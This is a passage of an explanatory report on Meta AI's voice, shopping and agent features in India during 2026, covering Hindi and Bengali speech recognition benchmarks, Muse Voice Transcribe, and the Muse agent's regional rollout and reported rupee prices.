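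The Mainstream wrote that shopping mode lets users buy directly in the Meta AI app, but Meta's post describes only searching, comparing and browsing. Inc42 reported that when Marketplace launched in India, Facebook charged no fee and left payment and delivery to the buyer and seller. If that is still the case, an Indian user who found a desk through the assistant would have to message the seller, judge whether the offer was genuine, agree on a price and arrange to collect the desk.

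Shopping mode would also have to match requests to listings across languages. A Bengali speaker might ask for a "porar table" when the seller has written "study table" in English or its Hindi equivalent. For new products, the assistant would need prices in rupees and shops that deliver to the user's address. Meta did not say in May which Indian shops it would include, or whether shopping mode would work by voice in Hindi or Bengali.

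The web results could still make the mode worth using where Marketplace has few listings. But the mode would then be much closer to an ordinary product search, and Meta would lose the advantage of local second-hand listings that a rival assistant may not be able to access.

### Cricket on the phone and on the glasses

Besides the option in the May launch, Indians can follow cricket by voice with Live Cricket Updates, a feature of Meta's Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses. The wearer says "Hey Meta, follow" and the name of a team or an upcoming match. The glasses then announce score changes, wickets (when a batter is out), milestones and the final result without being asked again. According to MySmartPrice's *Meta Brings Live Cricket Updates to Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta Glasses*, Meta presents this as a personal commentator without advertising breaks, for people in a meeting, at dinner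 or on their way to work.

In the phone app, by contrast, the user has to ask. Someone might say "India ka score kya hai?" ("What's India's score?") and get the score at that moment. If a wicket falls a minute later, the user has to ask again to hear about it. Keeping the voice conversation open in the background makes this easier, but none of the May reports describes the app announcing anything unprompted.

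The phone app is much better than the glasses on language and price. It is free, and users can ask the question in English, Hindi or Bengali. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses start at 22,400 rupees on Meta's Indian site, and MySmartPrice reported that their cricket updates were available only in English. That restriction is a little odd, because Meta had supported Hindi on the glasses since October 2025.

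It is unclear exactly when the glasses feature began. Meta describes it at the top of an October 2025 post, but almost certainly added that item later, because another copy of the post opens with the October features and has no cricket item above them. The MySmartPrice article, which treats the feature as new, was online by 28 June 2026, so Meta launched the updates between mid-October 2025 and late June 2026. A date near the end of that period seems most likely, because technology sites usually cover such launches within days. That would put the glasses feature after the May voice launch, but an earlier start is also possible, for instance at the beginning of the Indian Premier League season in the spring.

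Meta had not specified whether the updates cover every format of cricket or only certain tournaments. A listener would probably want far fewer alerts from a Test match, which can last five days, than from a Twenty20 match, which lasts about three hours. Meta also had not announced any plan to add other languages or sports.

### Missing reviews

No Indian reviewer appears to have published a hands-on test of Voice Conversations in Hindi or Bengali around the launch. The articles from that week explain what the feature is supposed to do and praise it in terms close to Meta's, but none describes trying it. Lakshmi writes that voice conversations are faster and that the assistant "keeps up" when the user changes the subject, without giving timings or an example conversation.

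There is good evidence that Meta launched the voice mode in India but, without hands-on tests, almost none about how well it worked. In an hour with the app, a reviewer could have checked whether it can follow a sentence that mixes Hindi and English, and whether its Bengali sounds natural to someone from Kolkata. The reviewer could also have asked for the score during a match and compared the answer with the television broadcast.

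## How a voice assistant handles Hindi, Bengali and mixed speech

There are no hands-on reviews of Voice Conversations in Hindi or Bengali, so the best clues to how well it works come from tests of similar software. Those tests suggest that the best speech recognizers now handle ordinary Hindi well and Bengali almost as well. Short questions, poor audio and regional varieties of Hindi still cause many more mistakes.

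### From the microphone to the reply

Suppose a user taps the voice button and says, "Aaj ka match ka score kya hai, and who is batting?" The first part is Hindi for "What's the score in today's match?" but includes the English words "match" and "score", and the rest is English.

The software first has to detect that someone is speaking. A small program, the voice activity detector, labels each fraction of a second as speech or not speech. It can exclude the noise of traffic and ceiling fans fairly easily, but a television is harder because it also produces speech.

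A speech recognizer then turns the sound into text. Some recognizers wait for a complete recording, but a voice assistant works better with a streaming one, which transcribes while the user is still talking, so most of the text is ready when the question ends. Mixed speech can cause errors if the recognizer processes the whole question as one language. A recognizer set to Hindi may transcribe the English phrase "who is batting" as the Hindi words that sound closest to it.

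The next step is endpointing, or deciding that the speaker has finished. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. If the limit is half a second and the user pauses for 0.7 seconds after "kya hai", the assistant will start giving the score before the user has asked about the batting. A limit of 1.5 seconds will let it catch both questions, but it will take longer to answer every request. More sophisticated systems also use the words to judge whether the speaker has finished. This may help less with mixed speech, because a Hindi sentence normally ends with its verb, so "Score kya hai" looks complete even when an English clause is about to follow.

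A language model then writes the answer, looking up live information if necessary, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. This program can start on the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. It can also mispronounce words in mixed text. If the model writes Hindi in Latin letters, "main" could be the Hindi word for "I" or the English adjective, which are pronounced differently.

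To let the user interrupt, the assistant has to keep the microphone on while it talks and subtract its own voice from the incoming sound. It also has to tell an interruption from encouragement. Hindi speakers often say "haan" ("yes") or "achha" ("I see") while someone else is talking, and an assistant that stopped every time would be tiresome. After an interruption, the assistant should record how much of its answer it had read out. Otherwise it may later refer to something the user never heard.

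The delays in these steps add up. If the system waits for 500 milliseconds of silence, then takes 125 to finish the transcript, 400 to write the first sentence of the answer and 200 to start speaking, the user waits about 1.2 seconds. The 125-millisecond figure comes from Kyutai, a French AI lab whose recognizer processes the last of the audio faster than real time once the speaker stops. The other three are only plausible values. The wait for silence is the longest delay in this example, so better endpointing could save more time than a faster language model.

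### One model or several

The system described so far is a chain of separate models, each passing its output to the next. The main alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound without a written transcript in between. Some of these models are "full-duplex", meaning they can process the user's speech while producing their own. PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning project, lists full-duplex support among a voice agent's needs, along with streaming recognition, voice activity detection and noise suppression.

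A chain is easier to build and check. If the assistant gives the score of the wrong match, an engineer can read the transcript and see whether the recognizer or the language model made the mistake. The company can also replace one part, such as the Bengali voice, without changing the rest. But the language model receives only the words, without the hesitation in the user's voice or the rising tone that turns a Hindi statement into a question. If the recognizer gets a word wrong, the language model can only guess the right one from context.

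A single model can use tone and timing and react faster, but it needs a lot of recorded conversation to learn from, which is likely much scarcer in Bengali than in English. Turn-taking is still an active research problem for these models. In June 2026, Kyutai published work on using reinforcement learning to improve how full-duplex models interact.

In an intermediate design, the language model takes in sound directly but writes text, which a separate program reads aloud. This would fit the published accounts of Muse Spark that list voice among its inputs and text as its only output.

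Meta has not said which of the three designs Voice Conversations uses. In its announcement of 12 May, quoted in TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026), Meta says only that the feature is "powered by Muse Spark", which could describe any of them. Nor does Meta explain there how the assistant decides that a user has finished speaking, or give a response time or an error rate for any language.

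### Muse Voice Transcribe

Meta was much more open about Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recognizer it released on 1 September 2026. *Meta's new AI transcription model can distinguish between multiple speakers and languages* (Bell, 2026) covered the launch. Meta described the recognizer as its first real-time model for perceiving audio and part of the Muse Spark family.

No source connects Muse Voice Transcribe to the voice mode launched in India in May. Meta said at the model's launch that it was already handling dictation in Meta AI for Mac and in Muse Code, and that developers could pay to use it through Meta's API. 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* explains that the dictation works in any program on the computer. If the model was Meta's first of its kind, the May voice mode probably ran on something else, though Meta could have been using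 an unreleased version.

Muse Voice Transcribe is the only Muse model whose speech processing Meta has described in detail. According to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026), the model divides incoming sound into 80-millisecond chunks, or 12.5 a second. It converts each chunk into one token, here a set of numbers that the model can process alongside pieces of text. After each chunk, it either takes in the next one or outputs a piece of text.

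A four-second question therefore becomes 50 chunks. If the model waits for six more chunks after a word before writing it, the word appears 480 milliseconds late. NVIDIA's *What streaming speech recognition models support audio chunk sizes under 100ms* gives the same 80 milliseconds as the minimum chunk size for two NVIDIA recognizers, and calls it the smallest of any production-ready open streaming model in 2026.

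Waiting improves accuracy because later sounds help identify earlier ones. The Hindi word "bas", meaning "enough", sounds almost the same as the English "bus", which Hindi speakers also use. If "karo" ("do") comes next, the speaker is telling someone to stop, but if "kab aayegi" ("when will it come") comes next, the speaker is asking about a bus. A recognizer that had to write each word immediately would often have to guess between the two.

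Meta's model transcribes easy words quickly and waits longer for hard ones, whereas many streaming recognizers use the same delay for every word. This could be especially useful for mixed speech, where the recognizer may need to identify which language a word belongs to, though Meta doesn't claim this in its statement.

Meta trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, multiplying a reward for a low word error rate by a reward for a short delay. Multiplying the rewards favours a balance between accuracy and speed. As an invented example, suppose each reward runs from 0 to 1, and one version of the model scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for speed, while another scores 0.7 for both. Adding the rewards would give both versions 1.4, but multiplying them gives the first 0.40 and the second 0.49. A version that instantly wrote nonsense would score 0 for accuracy and 1 for speed, so its combined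 reward would be 0 instead of the 1 it would get by adding.

The same model also detects when a speaker has finished (endpointing) and labels who is speaking in recordings of over an hour with more than 20 voices. At 12.5 chunks a second, an hour of sound becomes 45,000 audio tokens.

Pipecat's *Meta Speech-to-Text*, a guide for developers building voice assistants with the Pipecat framework, gives an example of endpointing in practice. Meta's service sends a signal when speech starts, a growing partial transcript, a signal when speech ends, and then a cleaned-up version of the text. Pipecat uses these signals only to divide up the transcript, and its own software decides when the user's turn is over and the assistant should reply. An assistant built on a good recognizer may therefore still interrupt the user, because other software may decide when it replies.

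Meta said that the model ranked first among streaming recognizers on Artificial Analysis' ranking on 1 September, and that no competing model offered a better combination of speed and accuracy. IANS' report of the statement gives no error rate for Hindi or any other Indian language, so these claims are weak evidence of how the model would perform in India.

### Does it recognize Bengali?

The reports disagree about which Indian languages Muse Voice Transcribe supports. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages and "validated" 25 of them for launch. IANS says five of these are major Indian languages but does not name them. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), in *ਬੋਲਦੇ ਹੀ ਟੈਸਟ ’ਚ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗੀ ਆਵਾਜ਼*, lists Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. If that list is correct, Meta left out Bengali less than four months after launching voice conversations in India in English, Hindi and Bengali.

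Bengali appears in Pipecat's guide, which lists 25 languages, the same number that Meta validated. Six of them are major Indian languages: Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The guide lists Malay, a Southeast Asian language, but not Malayalam, so somebody may have confused the two names. The guide also doesn't fully match Meta's count, which has five Indian languages. The guide is probably more reliable, because developers would quickly notice if it named a language that the service did not accept. Bengali is therefore very likely among the 25 that Meta validated.

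The guide also says that, for mixed speech, a developer can give the service a list of expected languages, such as Hindi and English, and the model will favour words from those languages. If no language is set, the model tries to detect it. Pipecat's default is English alone, so a developer in India who forgot to change it could get worse results for Hindi speech, even though the model supports Hindi.

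### When a correct transcript counts as wrong

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They count the words that the recognizer substituted, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in a correct human transcript. A rate of 10% means roughly one mistake per ten words. The rate can exceed 100% if the recognizer adds enough words.

This measure works poorly for mixed speech, which can often be written correctly in more than one way. "Aaj ka match ka score kya hai, and who is batting?" has 11 words. A human transcriber might write the Hindi words in Devanagari and the English words in Latin letters. If the recognizer instead writes "match" and "score" as मैच and स्कोर, as Hindi newspapers do, that counts as two substitutions and an error rate of 2/11, or 18%, although the recognizer misheard nothing. If it writes all six English words in Devanagari, the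 rate rises to 6/11, or 55%.

A recognizer that wrote "who is betting" instead would make only one error, a rate of 9%, so it would score better even though its user would get a worse answer. The choice of script hardly matters for an assistant, since a good language model can read मैच as easily as "match". It matters more for dictation, where the user has to read the text and may send it to someone.

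Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*. They ran a recognizer on recordings in 22 Indian languages and had experienced transcribers correct its output. The transcribers left any spelling they considered valid. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones in 20.4% of words on average. Some of this difference came from human mistakes and unclear audio.

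The researchers solved this by accepting several versions of each word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the alternatives, and 61 native speakers corrected them. The alternatives included different spellings of English words, words written joined or separately, and numbers written as digits or in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own error rate as a recognizer then fell from 19.5% to 11.6% in Hindi and from 22.2% to 12.8% in Bengali, because about two-fifths of its apparent mistakes were acceptable spellings.

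This correction can also change comparisons between systems. In Tamil, Gemini was 17.4 points behind the best recognizer under the ordinary measure and 4.3 points behind under the new one. Readers comparing published error rates for Indian languages need to know which measure the researchers used, because a company could appear to have improved a lot just by matching the test's spelling.

### How well recognizers do in Hindi and Bengali

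The most useful recent test is Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues' *Voice of India* (2026), which uses the more forgiving measure. The researchers, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the media company Josh Talks, paid people across India to have unscripted conversations in pairs about everyday topics. It has 536 hours of speech from more than 36,000 people in 15 languages, including 46.9 hours of Hindi and 50.3 hours of Bengali. Most of the test is private, so developers cannot easily train their systems to do well on it.

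The researchers tested 14 recognizers. The table gives word error rates, in per cent, for eleven of them in Hindi, Bengali and Bhojpuri, which the Indian census counts as a form of Hindi.

| Recognizer | Hindi | Bengali | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 8.5 | 18.4 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8 | 9.1 | 36.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
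| Indic Conformer (open source) | 8.2 | 10.7 | 35.4 |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3 | 12.6 | 22.6 |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 13.0 | 28.9 | 45.8 |
| Meta OmniASR LLM 7B (open source) | 13.7 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 19.3 | 103.8 | 46.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 19.6 | 21.1 | 49.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 44.9 | 49.0 |

The best systems made few errors in Hindi and Bengali. At Sarvam Audio's rate, an 11-word Bengali question would contain about 0.7 errors on average, and many questions would contain none. All the systems in the table did worse in Bengali than in Hindi, but the gap was about one to four points for the best six.

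Meta's own open-source recognizer, OmniASR, did worse. It got about one Hindi word in seven wrong and nearly one Bengali word in four, which would mean two or three errors in an 11-word Bengali question. Meta has never said that Voice Conversations uses OmniASR, so the feature may not perform like this. Sarvam's recognizer made fewer than half as many errors in Hindi as OmniASR, which helps explain why Meta might have gone to Sarvam for help with Hindi on its glasses in 2025.

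Bengali does not seem inherently harder to recognize than Hindi. In the earlier study by Bhogale and colleagues, two recognizers built for Indian languages did slightly better in Bengali. One had an error rate of 7.7% in Bengali and 8.9% in Hindi after the spelling correction. The wide gaps for some international products in the table may therefore depend more on how much Bengali their developers used in training.

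Results were much worse for Bhojpuri speakers. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best system for Bhojpuri, made three times as many errors as in Hindi. *Voice of India*, by Bhogale and colleagues, also reports average error rates by district, which ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat in the south. Rates were generally below 10% in districts across the main Hindi-speaking states, but higher in northern Bihar, where many people speak Bhojpuri or Maithili. They could be higher still for people who had moved away from their language's home region. For Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, the error rate was between 55% and 65%.

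Poor audio also raised error rates. When the researchers sorted the recordings into four groups by sound quality, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, averaged across languages, rose from 13.4% in the clearest group to 23.4% in the worst, and ElevenLabs' rose from 15.3% to 25.2%. The effect of a very noisy street is probably larger, because the researchers had already discarded the recordings with the lowest quality scores.

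The finding most relevant to an assistant is that short utterances produced more errors. Amazon's error rate was 10.5% for speech lasting more than five seconds and 18.7% for speech under two seconds. A short utterance gives the recognizer less context. People often talk for longer than that in conversation, but asking a phone "India ka score kya hai?" takes only a second or two. In other ways the test may be harder than ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately favoured recordings with rare words, and people may speak more clearly to a machine than to a friend.

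Neither study gives a separate error rate for sentences that mix Hindi or Bengali with English. Both include such sentences, which are normal in Indian conversation, so their overall figures cover mixed speech to some extent. *Voice of India* also found that recognizers did slightly worse with higher-income speakers, and suggests that these speakers may mix languages more. The small gap is mild evidence that ordinary mixing is no longer a serious obstacle for the best systems, but a direct test would be much more convincing.

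Recognizers have improved since April. Two days after Meta's launch, Microsoft AI said in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) that its model ranks first across 60 languages on FLEURS, a widely used public test. Such claims call for caution, because Bhogale and colleagues found that recognizers with low error rates on FLEURS often did much worse on the team's own recordings. They argued that developers can fit their systems too closely to a test that anyone can download.

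### Getting the score right

Perfect recognition would still not give Muse Spark today's cricket score. A language model's knowledge comes mainly from its training data, which Meta collected before the match began. To answer, the assistant has to look the score up while the user waits. Meta does not appear to have explained how the voice mode does this or who supplies the scores. Assistants generally do something like this:

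1. The language model works out that the answer depends on current information, so it should not answer from memory.
2. It turns the question into a search. "Aaj ka match" becomes a date in Indian time and, if possible, the names of two teams.
3. Other software sends the search to a web search engine or a sports data service and returns the results.
4. The model picks out the right match and reads the score, the batters' names and the time of the last update.
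5. It writes a short answer in the user's language, and the assistant reads it aloud.

The first step can fail if the model answers from memory and gives a plausible score that it made up or took from an old match. Language models generally have difficulty with questions whose answers change, and in May 2026 Kyutai published Kairos, a benchmark of such questions.

Old data is a more ordinary problem. A Twenty20 match has 240 scheduled balls, or roughly one every 45 seconds. If the data service updates once a minute, the score will often be a ball behind. That is tolerable, except when the ball took a wicket and the assistant says the dismissed batter is still in. Web search can be much worse, because it may return a match report stored an hour earlier. Someone listening to a spoken answer cannot see the time on the page, which a person reading it on a phone might notice.

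The assistant can also find the wrong match. The Indian Premier League often schedules two matches a day at weekends, and India's men's and women's teams sometimes play on the same day, so "today's match" could mean any of these. The assistant could ask which one the user means, or guess from the time and say which match it chose.

News questions have similar problems, and sources may also disagree. Early reports of a train accident, for example, often give different casualty figures. If the assistant answers a Bengali question from English articles, it has to translate names and figures correctly as well as find them.

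A misheard name can cause an error that is hard to spot. Ishan Kishan and Ishant Sharma are both Indian cricketers, one a batter and the other a fast bowler. If a user asks about Ishan and the recognizer transcribes "Ishant", the lookup may succeed but return the wrong player's figures. A system with an excellent word error rate can still make this mistake, because that measure counts an error in a player's name the same as an error in a common Hindi word like "ka" or "hai".

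Developers can reduce this risk by giving the recognizer a list of likely names. Muse Voice Transcribe accepts a list of keywords, so an assistant could load the names of everyone playing that day. According to Pipecat, listing a word makes it more likely to be recognized but does not guarantee its spelling. The list would not help if both players were on it. A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to include the player's full name and the match in its answer, so the user can hear the mistake and correct it.

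## Meta AI in India from June to December 2026

In May, Meta promised to bring Live AI and shopping mode to the Meta AI app in India, and to run the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger there on Muse Spark. No Meta page or Indian news report appears to confirm that any of this had happened by early December 2026. The lack of confirmation doesn't show that the features were missing, because much of the Indian coverage from the autumn concerns a different product, the Muse agent.

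### The features promised in May

The promise Meta is most likely to have kept is bringing Muse Spark to WhatsApp and its other apps. In its update of 12 May, Meta limited the release on glasses to the United States and Canada but set no such limit for the apps, where the model was starting to appear in search bars, group chats and posts. It would also be odd for Meta to keep running the older Llama model for India alone for another seven months. But users can't easily tell which model they are using, so Meta could have made the change without any Indian reporter noticing.

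Live AI is more doubtful. According to Meta's undated help page *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the glasses version works in English, and Meta is releasing it gradually in the United States and Canada. The phone version is a separate release and could have reached India sooner, but the page suggests Hindi and Bengali were not early priorities for the feature.

During a Live AI session on the glasses, the camera and microphone stay on, and the assistant can refer back to what the camera has shown. A wearer can look at one landmark, then another, and ask whether they date from the same time. In the phone app, users can instead take a photo and type or speak a question about it, according to Meta's general help page. Someone fixing a leaking tap could use a photo, but would have to take another after each attempted repair.

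There is even less evidence about shopping mode. Anyone reporting its arrival in India would also need to specify whether it included Facebook Marketplace listings, since Meta could release the mode without them.

Meta does not appear to have added any language to Voice Conversations beyond English, Hindi and Bengali. IANS reported that Muse Voice Transcribe, Meta's September speech recognizer, supports five Indian languages, but Meta has not linked that model to the phone app's voice mode.

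| Feature | What Meta had promised India in May | Evidence by early December | Likely position in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | "Soon" | No Indian confirmation, but no stated exclusion | Probably available |
| Live AI in the phone app | Later in 2026 | No Indian confirmation; glasses version in English, for the US and Canada | Uncertain |
| Shopping mode with Marketplace listings | Later in 2026 | No Indian confirmation | Uncertain |
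| More languages in Voice Conversations | Nothing | No announcement found | Probably unchanged |

### Changes inside WhatsApp

The clearest Indian launch of the period was for businesses. On 8 July, India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) reported the launch of an AI assistant that answers customers for companies and helps with sales. WhatsApp also added ways to find businesses within the app.

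Unlike Meta AI, which helps the person asking the question, the business agent replies to customers on the seller's behalf. If a sari shop in Kolkata receives forty messages overnight about prices and delivery, the agent could answer them before the owner wakes up. How useful it is to such a shop will depend heavily on how well it handles Bengali.

The business agent also fits the way Meta earns money in India, because a click-to-WhatsApp ad is worth more if customers get a quick reply. Like shopping mode, the new search features help people find sellers, but they don't compare used and new products side by side.

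Meta also released an image model, Muse Image, in July. According to The Star's *Meta expands generative AI tools with Muse Image rollout* (2026), it lets people make pictures in their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI and edit them by sketching or writing on them. Basic use is free. Meta began the rollout in "select countries", and it is unclear whether India was one.

The same model powers more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram users responded angrily after Meta let people apply AI effects to other people's public photos without the owners' explicit permission.

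Newer language models made less visible difference. Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July as a public preview, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices matter to developers who pay for the model, but Indians already used Meta AI for free. There seem to be no reports that Muse Spark 1.1 or October's Muse Wonder models changed the assistant specifically for Indian users.

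In November, WhatsApp began adding separate Meta AI conversations to the main chat list in its Android app, at least for people testing early versions, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026). A user could keep one conversation for recipes and another for a child's homework, give each a name and picture, and use a filter to find them.

### The Muse agent

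Meta launched its most important AI product of the autumn, the Muse agent, in the United States on 8 September, but Indians could not officially use it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a "secure, private personal AI agent" that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. Meta had called it Hatch internally, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

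Meta AI and the Muse agent both run on Muse Spark, but Meta AI mostly answers questions, while the Muse agent carries out tasks. If a user asks about trains from Kolkata to Puri, Meta AI might list the departures, but the Muse agent is meant to also book a seat.

The user makes a request in a chat window, and the agent works out a plan. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reports that the agent carries out the job once the user has authorised it, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps stop it from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved. The first agent does this work on a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that each agent has a built-in browser that the user can watch.

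That arrangement probably costs Meta much more than a chat reply. An agent comparing flights may open dozens of web pages, and the model has to process each one. Axios reported that the Muse agent carries no advertising, though Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Wang expected the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users, and subscriptions from the heaviest users to help pay for computing.

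India would be a hard market for this business model because it could bring a very large number of free users, and Meta earns far less from each user there than in the United States. This may be partly why Meta started elsewhere, though it does not appear to have given a reason.

The agent's launch in Canada followed on 18 September. By 10 November it was also live in Japan and Singapore, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026). It had reached the United Kingdom by 24 November, when Manga's *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (2026) covered the launch.

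### India's waitlist and the reported prices

Some Indians first came across the Muse agent through Instagram. On 8 October, Kapoor (2026) reported in *Meta Muse not available in India* that its icon had appeared among the options for sharing a post or Reel. Tapping it brought up a "Get app" button, which led to a message that the app was "not available in your country".

A month later, Free Press Journal reported that Meta was placing Indian users on a waitlist. This might mean that Meta had begun preparing to launch in India, but the two reports may describe different ways of trying to join. No report of an Indian launch seems to have appeared between then and 5 December.

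Free Press Journal also cited a report in The Hindu, a national newspaper, that rupee prices had appeared for the two paid plans, though Meta had not confirmed them. The table compares the rupee prices with the American prices and with the rough conversions Free Press Journal quotes from another outlet.

| Plan | US price per month | Rough conversion | Reported Indian price per month | Reported weekly limit |
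|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $20 | 1,900 rupees | 1,799 rupees | 500 million tokens |
| Max | $100 | 9,500 rupees | 8,999 rupees | 3 billion tokens |

If the reported prices are right, Indians would pay about 5% less than Americans, a small discount given India's much lower incomes. Buying through Apple's or Google's app store could cost slightly more. ChatGPT Go costs 399 rupees a month, less than a quarter of the reported Power price, but the two aren't equivalent because Power is for heavy users of an agent. At these prices, most Indians would probably stay on the free tier. Free Press Journal gives no figure for that tier's limits.

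Prices in rupees suggest that Meta was planning an Indian launch, but they don't show when it would happen. Companies often set local prices well before they release a product, and sometimes change them.

The Hindu also reportedly found that some people got around the restriction by signing up through a VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another country, and kept their access in India after turning it off. Meta's terms require users to be physically in a supported country, and Meta may suspend the linked Meta account of anyone who breaks this rule. Early access would not be worth that risk for someone who uses the account to run a business on Instagram.

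Free Press Journal reported that Meta had also said "Muse" would come to Ray-Ban Meta glasses in India "in the coming months". The newspaper presented this as news about the agent, but Meta could have meant the Muse Spark model. That would be a much smaller change for Indian owners, who would get a better model behind the same assistant.

### A second voice mode

On 5 November Meta also announced voice for the Muse agent and animated characters to represent it. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) places both features in the Muse app. This voice mode is separate from Voice Conversations in the Meta AI app. The Muse app was still closed to Indians, so Hindi and Bengali speakers in India could not try the new voice mode.

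If Meta improves speech mainly in the Muse app, Indians could be left with an older voice mode until the agent arrives. But the two products share a language model and could also share speech software, in which case work on one would help the other.

### Will the Muse agent replace Meta AI in WhatsApp?

A November Free Press Journal article mentions reports that WhatsApp may soon replace Meta AI with the Muse agent. There is little available evidence for a replacement, and most of it fits other explanations at least as well.

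The October reports were based on unreleased software. Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज?* (2026), a Hindi article of 17 October, describes code shared by a well-known tipster. The code suggested that the Muse agent would be able to read end-to-end encrypted WhatsApp chats, which normally only the participants can read. The user would first have to set a security PIN in Messenger. Pratahkal's *WhatsApp में जुड़ सकता है Meta का Muse AI* (2026), published the same day, also reported the hints but cautioned that they had not been officially confirmed.

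It seems strange to require a PIN in Messenger to open WhatsApp chats. Messenger uses a PIN to protect the history of its own encrypted chats, so the code may concern Messenger, or both apps. Either way, letting an agent read chats is different from removing the existing assistant. Developers also change or abandon many features after writing code for them.

Another possible clue came in September, when some WhatsApp users complained on Reddit that tagging @Meta AI in group chats no longer worked. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported that WhatsApp had not confirmed any change. A fault or a limited test could explain the complaints as easily as a plan to retire the assistant.

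The November test version reported by WABetaInfo is evidence against Meta removing the product soon, since companies don't usually give a product its own chats and filter just before dropping it. However, Meta could later put the Muse agent behind the same screens, especially since Muse users can also name their agent and choose how it looks.

By December, people in at least some places could apparently connect the Muse agent to WhatsApp. *¿Cómo desactivar Muse de WhatsApp?* (Franco, 2026), an article from a Mexican news site, explains how to disconnect the agent, delete the chat and remove what it has stored about the user. Since people can disconnect it, the agent seems more like an optional extra than a replacement for Meta AI. The article is not evidence that the connection works in India.

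The Muse agent therefore looks unlikely to fully replace Meta AI in India in the near term, partly because Meta would first have to open the agent there. A full replacement is quite plausible in the longer term, since the agent is the centrepiece of Zuckerberg's plans and having two assistants with overlapping abilities is confusing.

### What a replacement would mean in Hindi and Bengali

A change in WhatsApp would affect typed conversations most. Someone who types in Hindi to ask Meta AI for a recipe or help with a letter would need the Muse agent to handle the same requests. Voice Conversations should continue as before, because it runs in the separate Meta AI app.

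Muse Spark already answers Hindi and Bengali speakers in Voice Conversations, so the language model itself is unlikely to be the obstacle. But a misunderstanding can do more harm in a task than in a chat. The Hindi word "parson", for example, can mean either the day before yesterday or the day after tomorrow. If Meta AI misunderstands it in a chat, the user can ask again, but if the Muse agent misunderstands it while booking a train, the user may pay for a ticket on the wrong date. The approval step would help only if the agent showed the date clearly in a language the user reads well.

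The agent would also have to work with Indian websites and payment systems, which matters less for an assistant that only answers questions. For example, it could fully understand a request in Bengali but be unable to complete a payment that requires a bank's one-time password.

If the Muse agent replaced the old assistant, teenagers on WhatsApp would lose access under the current rules, because the agent's users must be at least 18. A 16-year-old who practises English with Meta AI could continue only if Meta kept the old assistant or changed the age limit. Adults who only want quick answers might also dislike the agent's usage caps, even if the free tier covered most of what they do.
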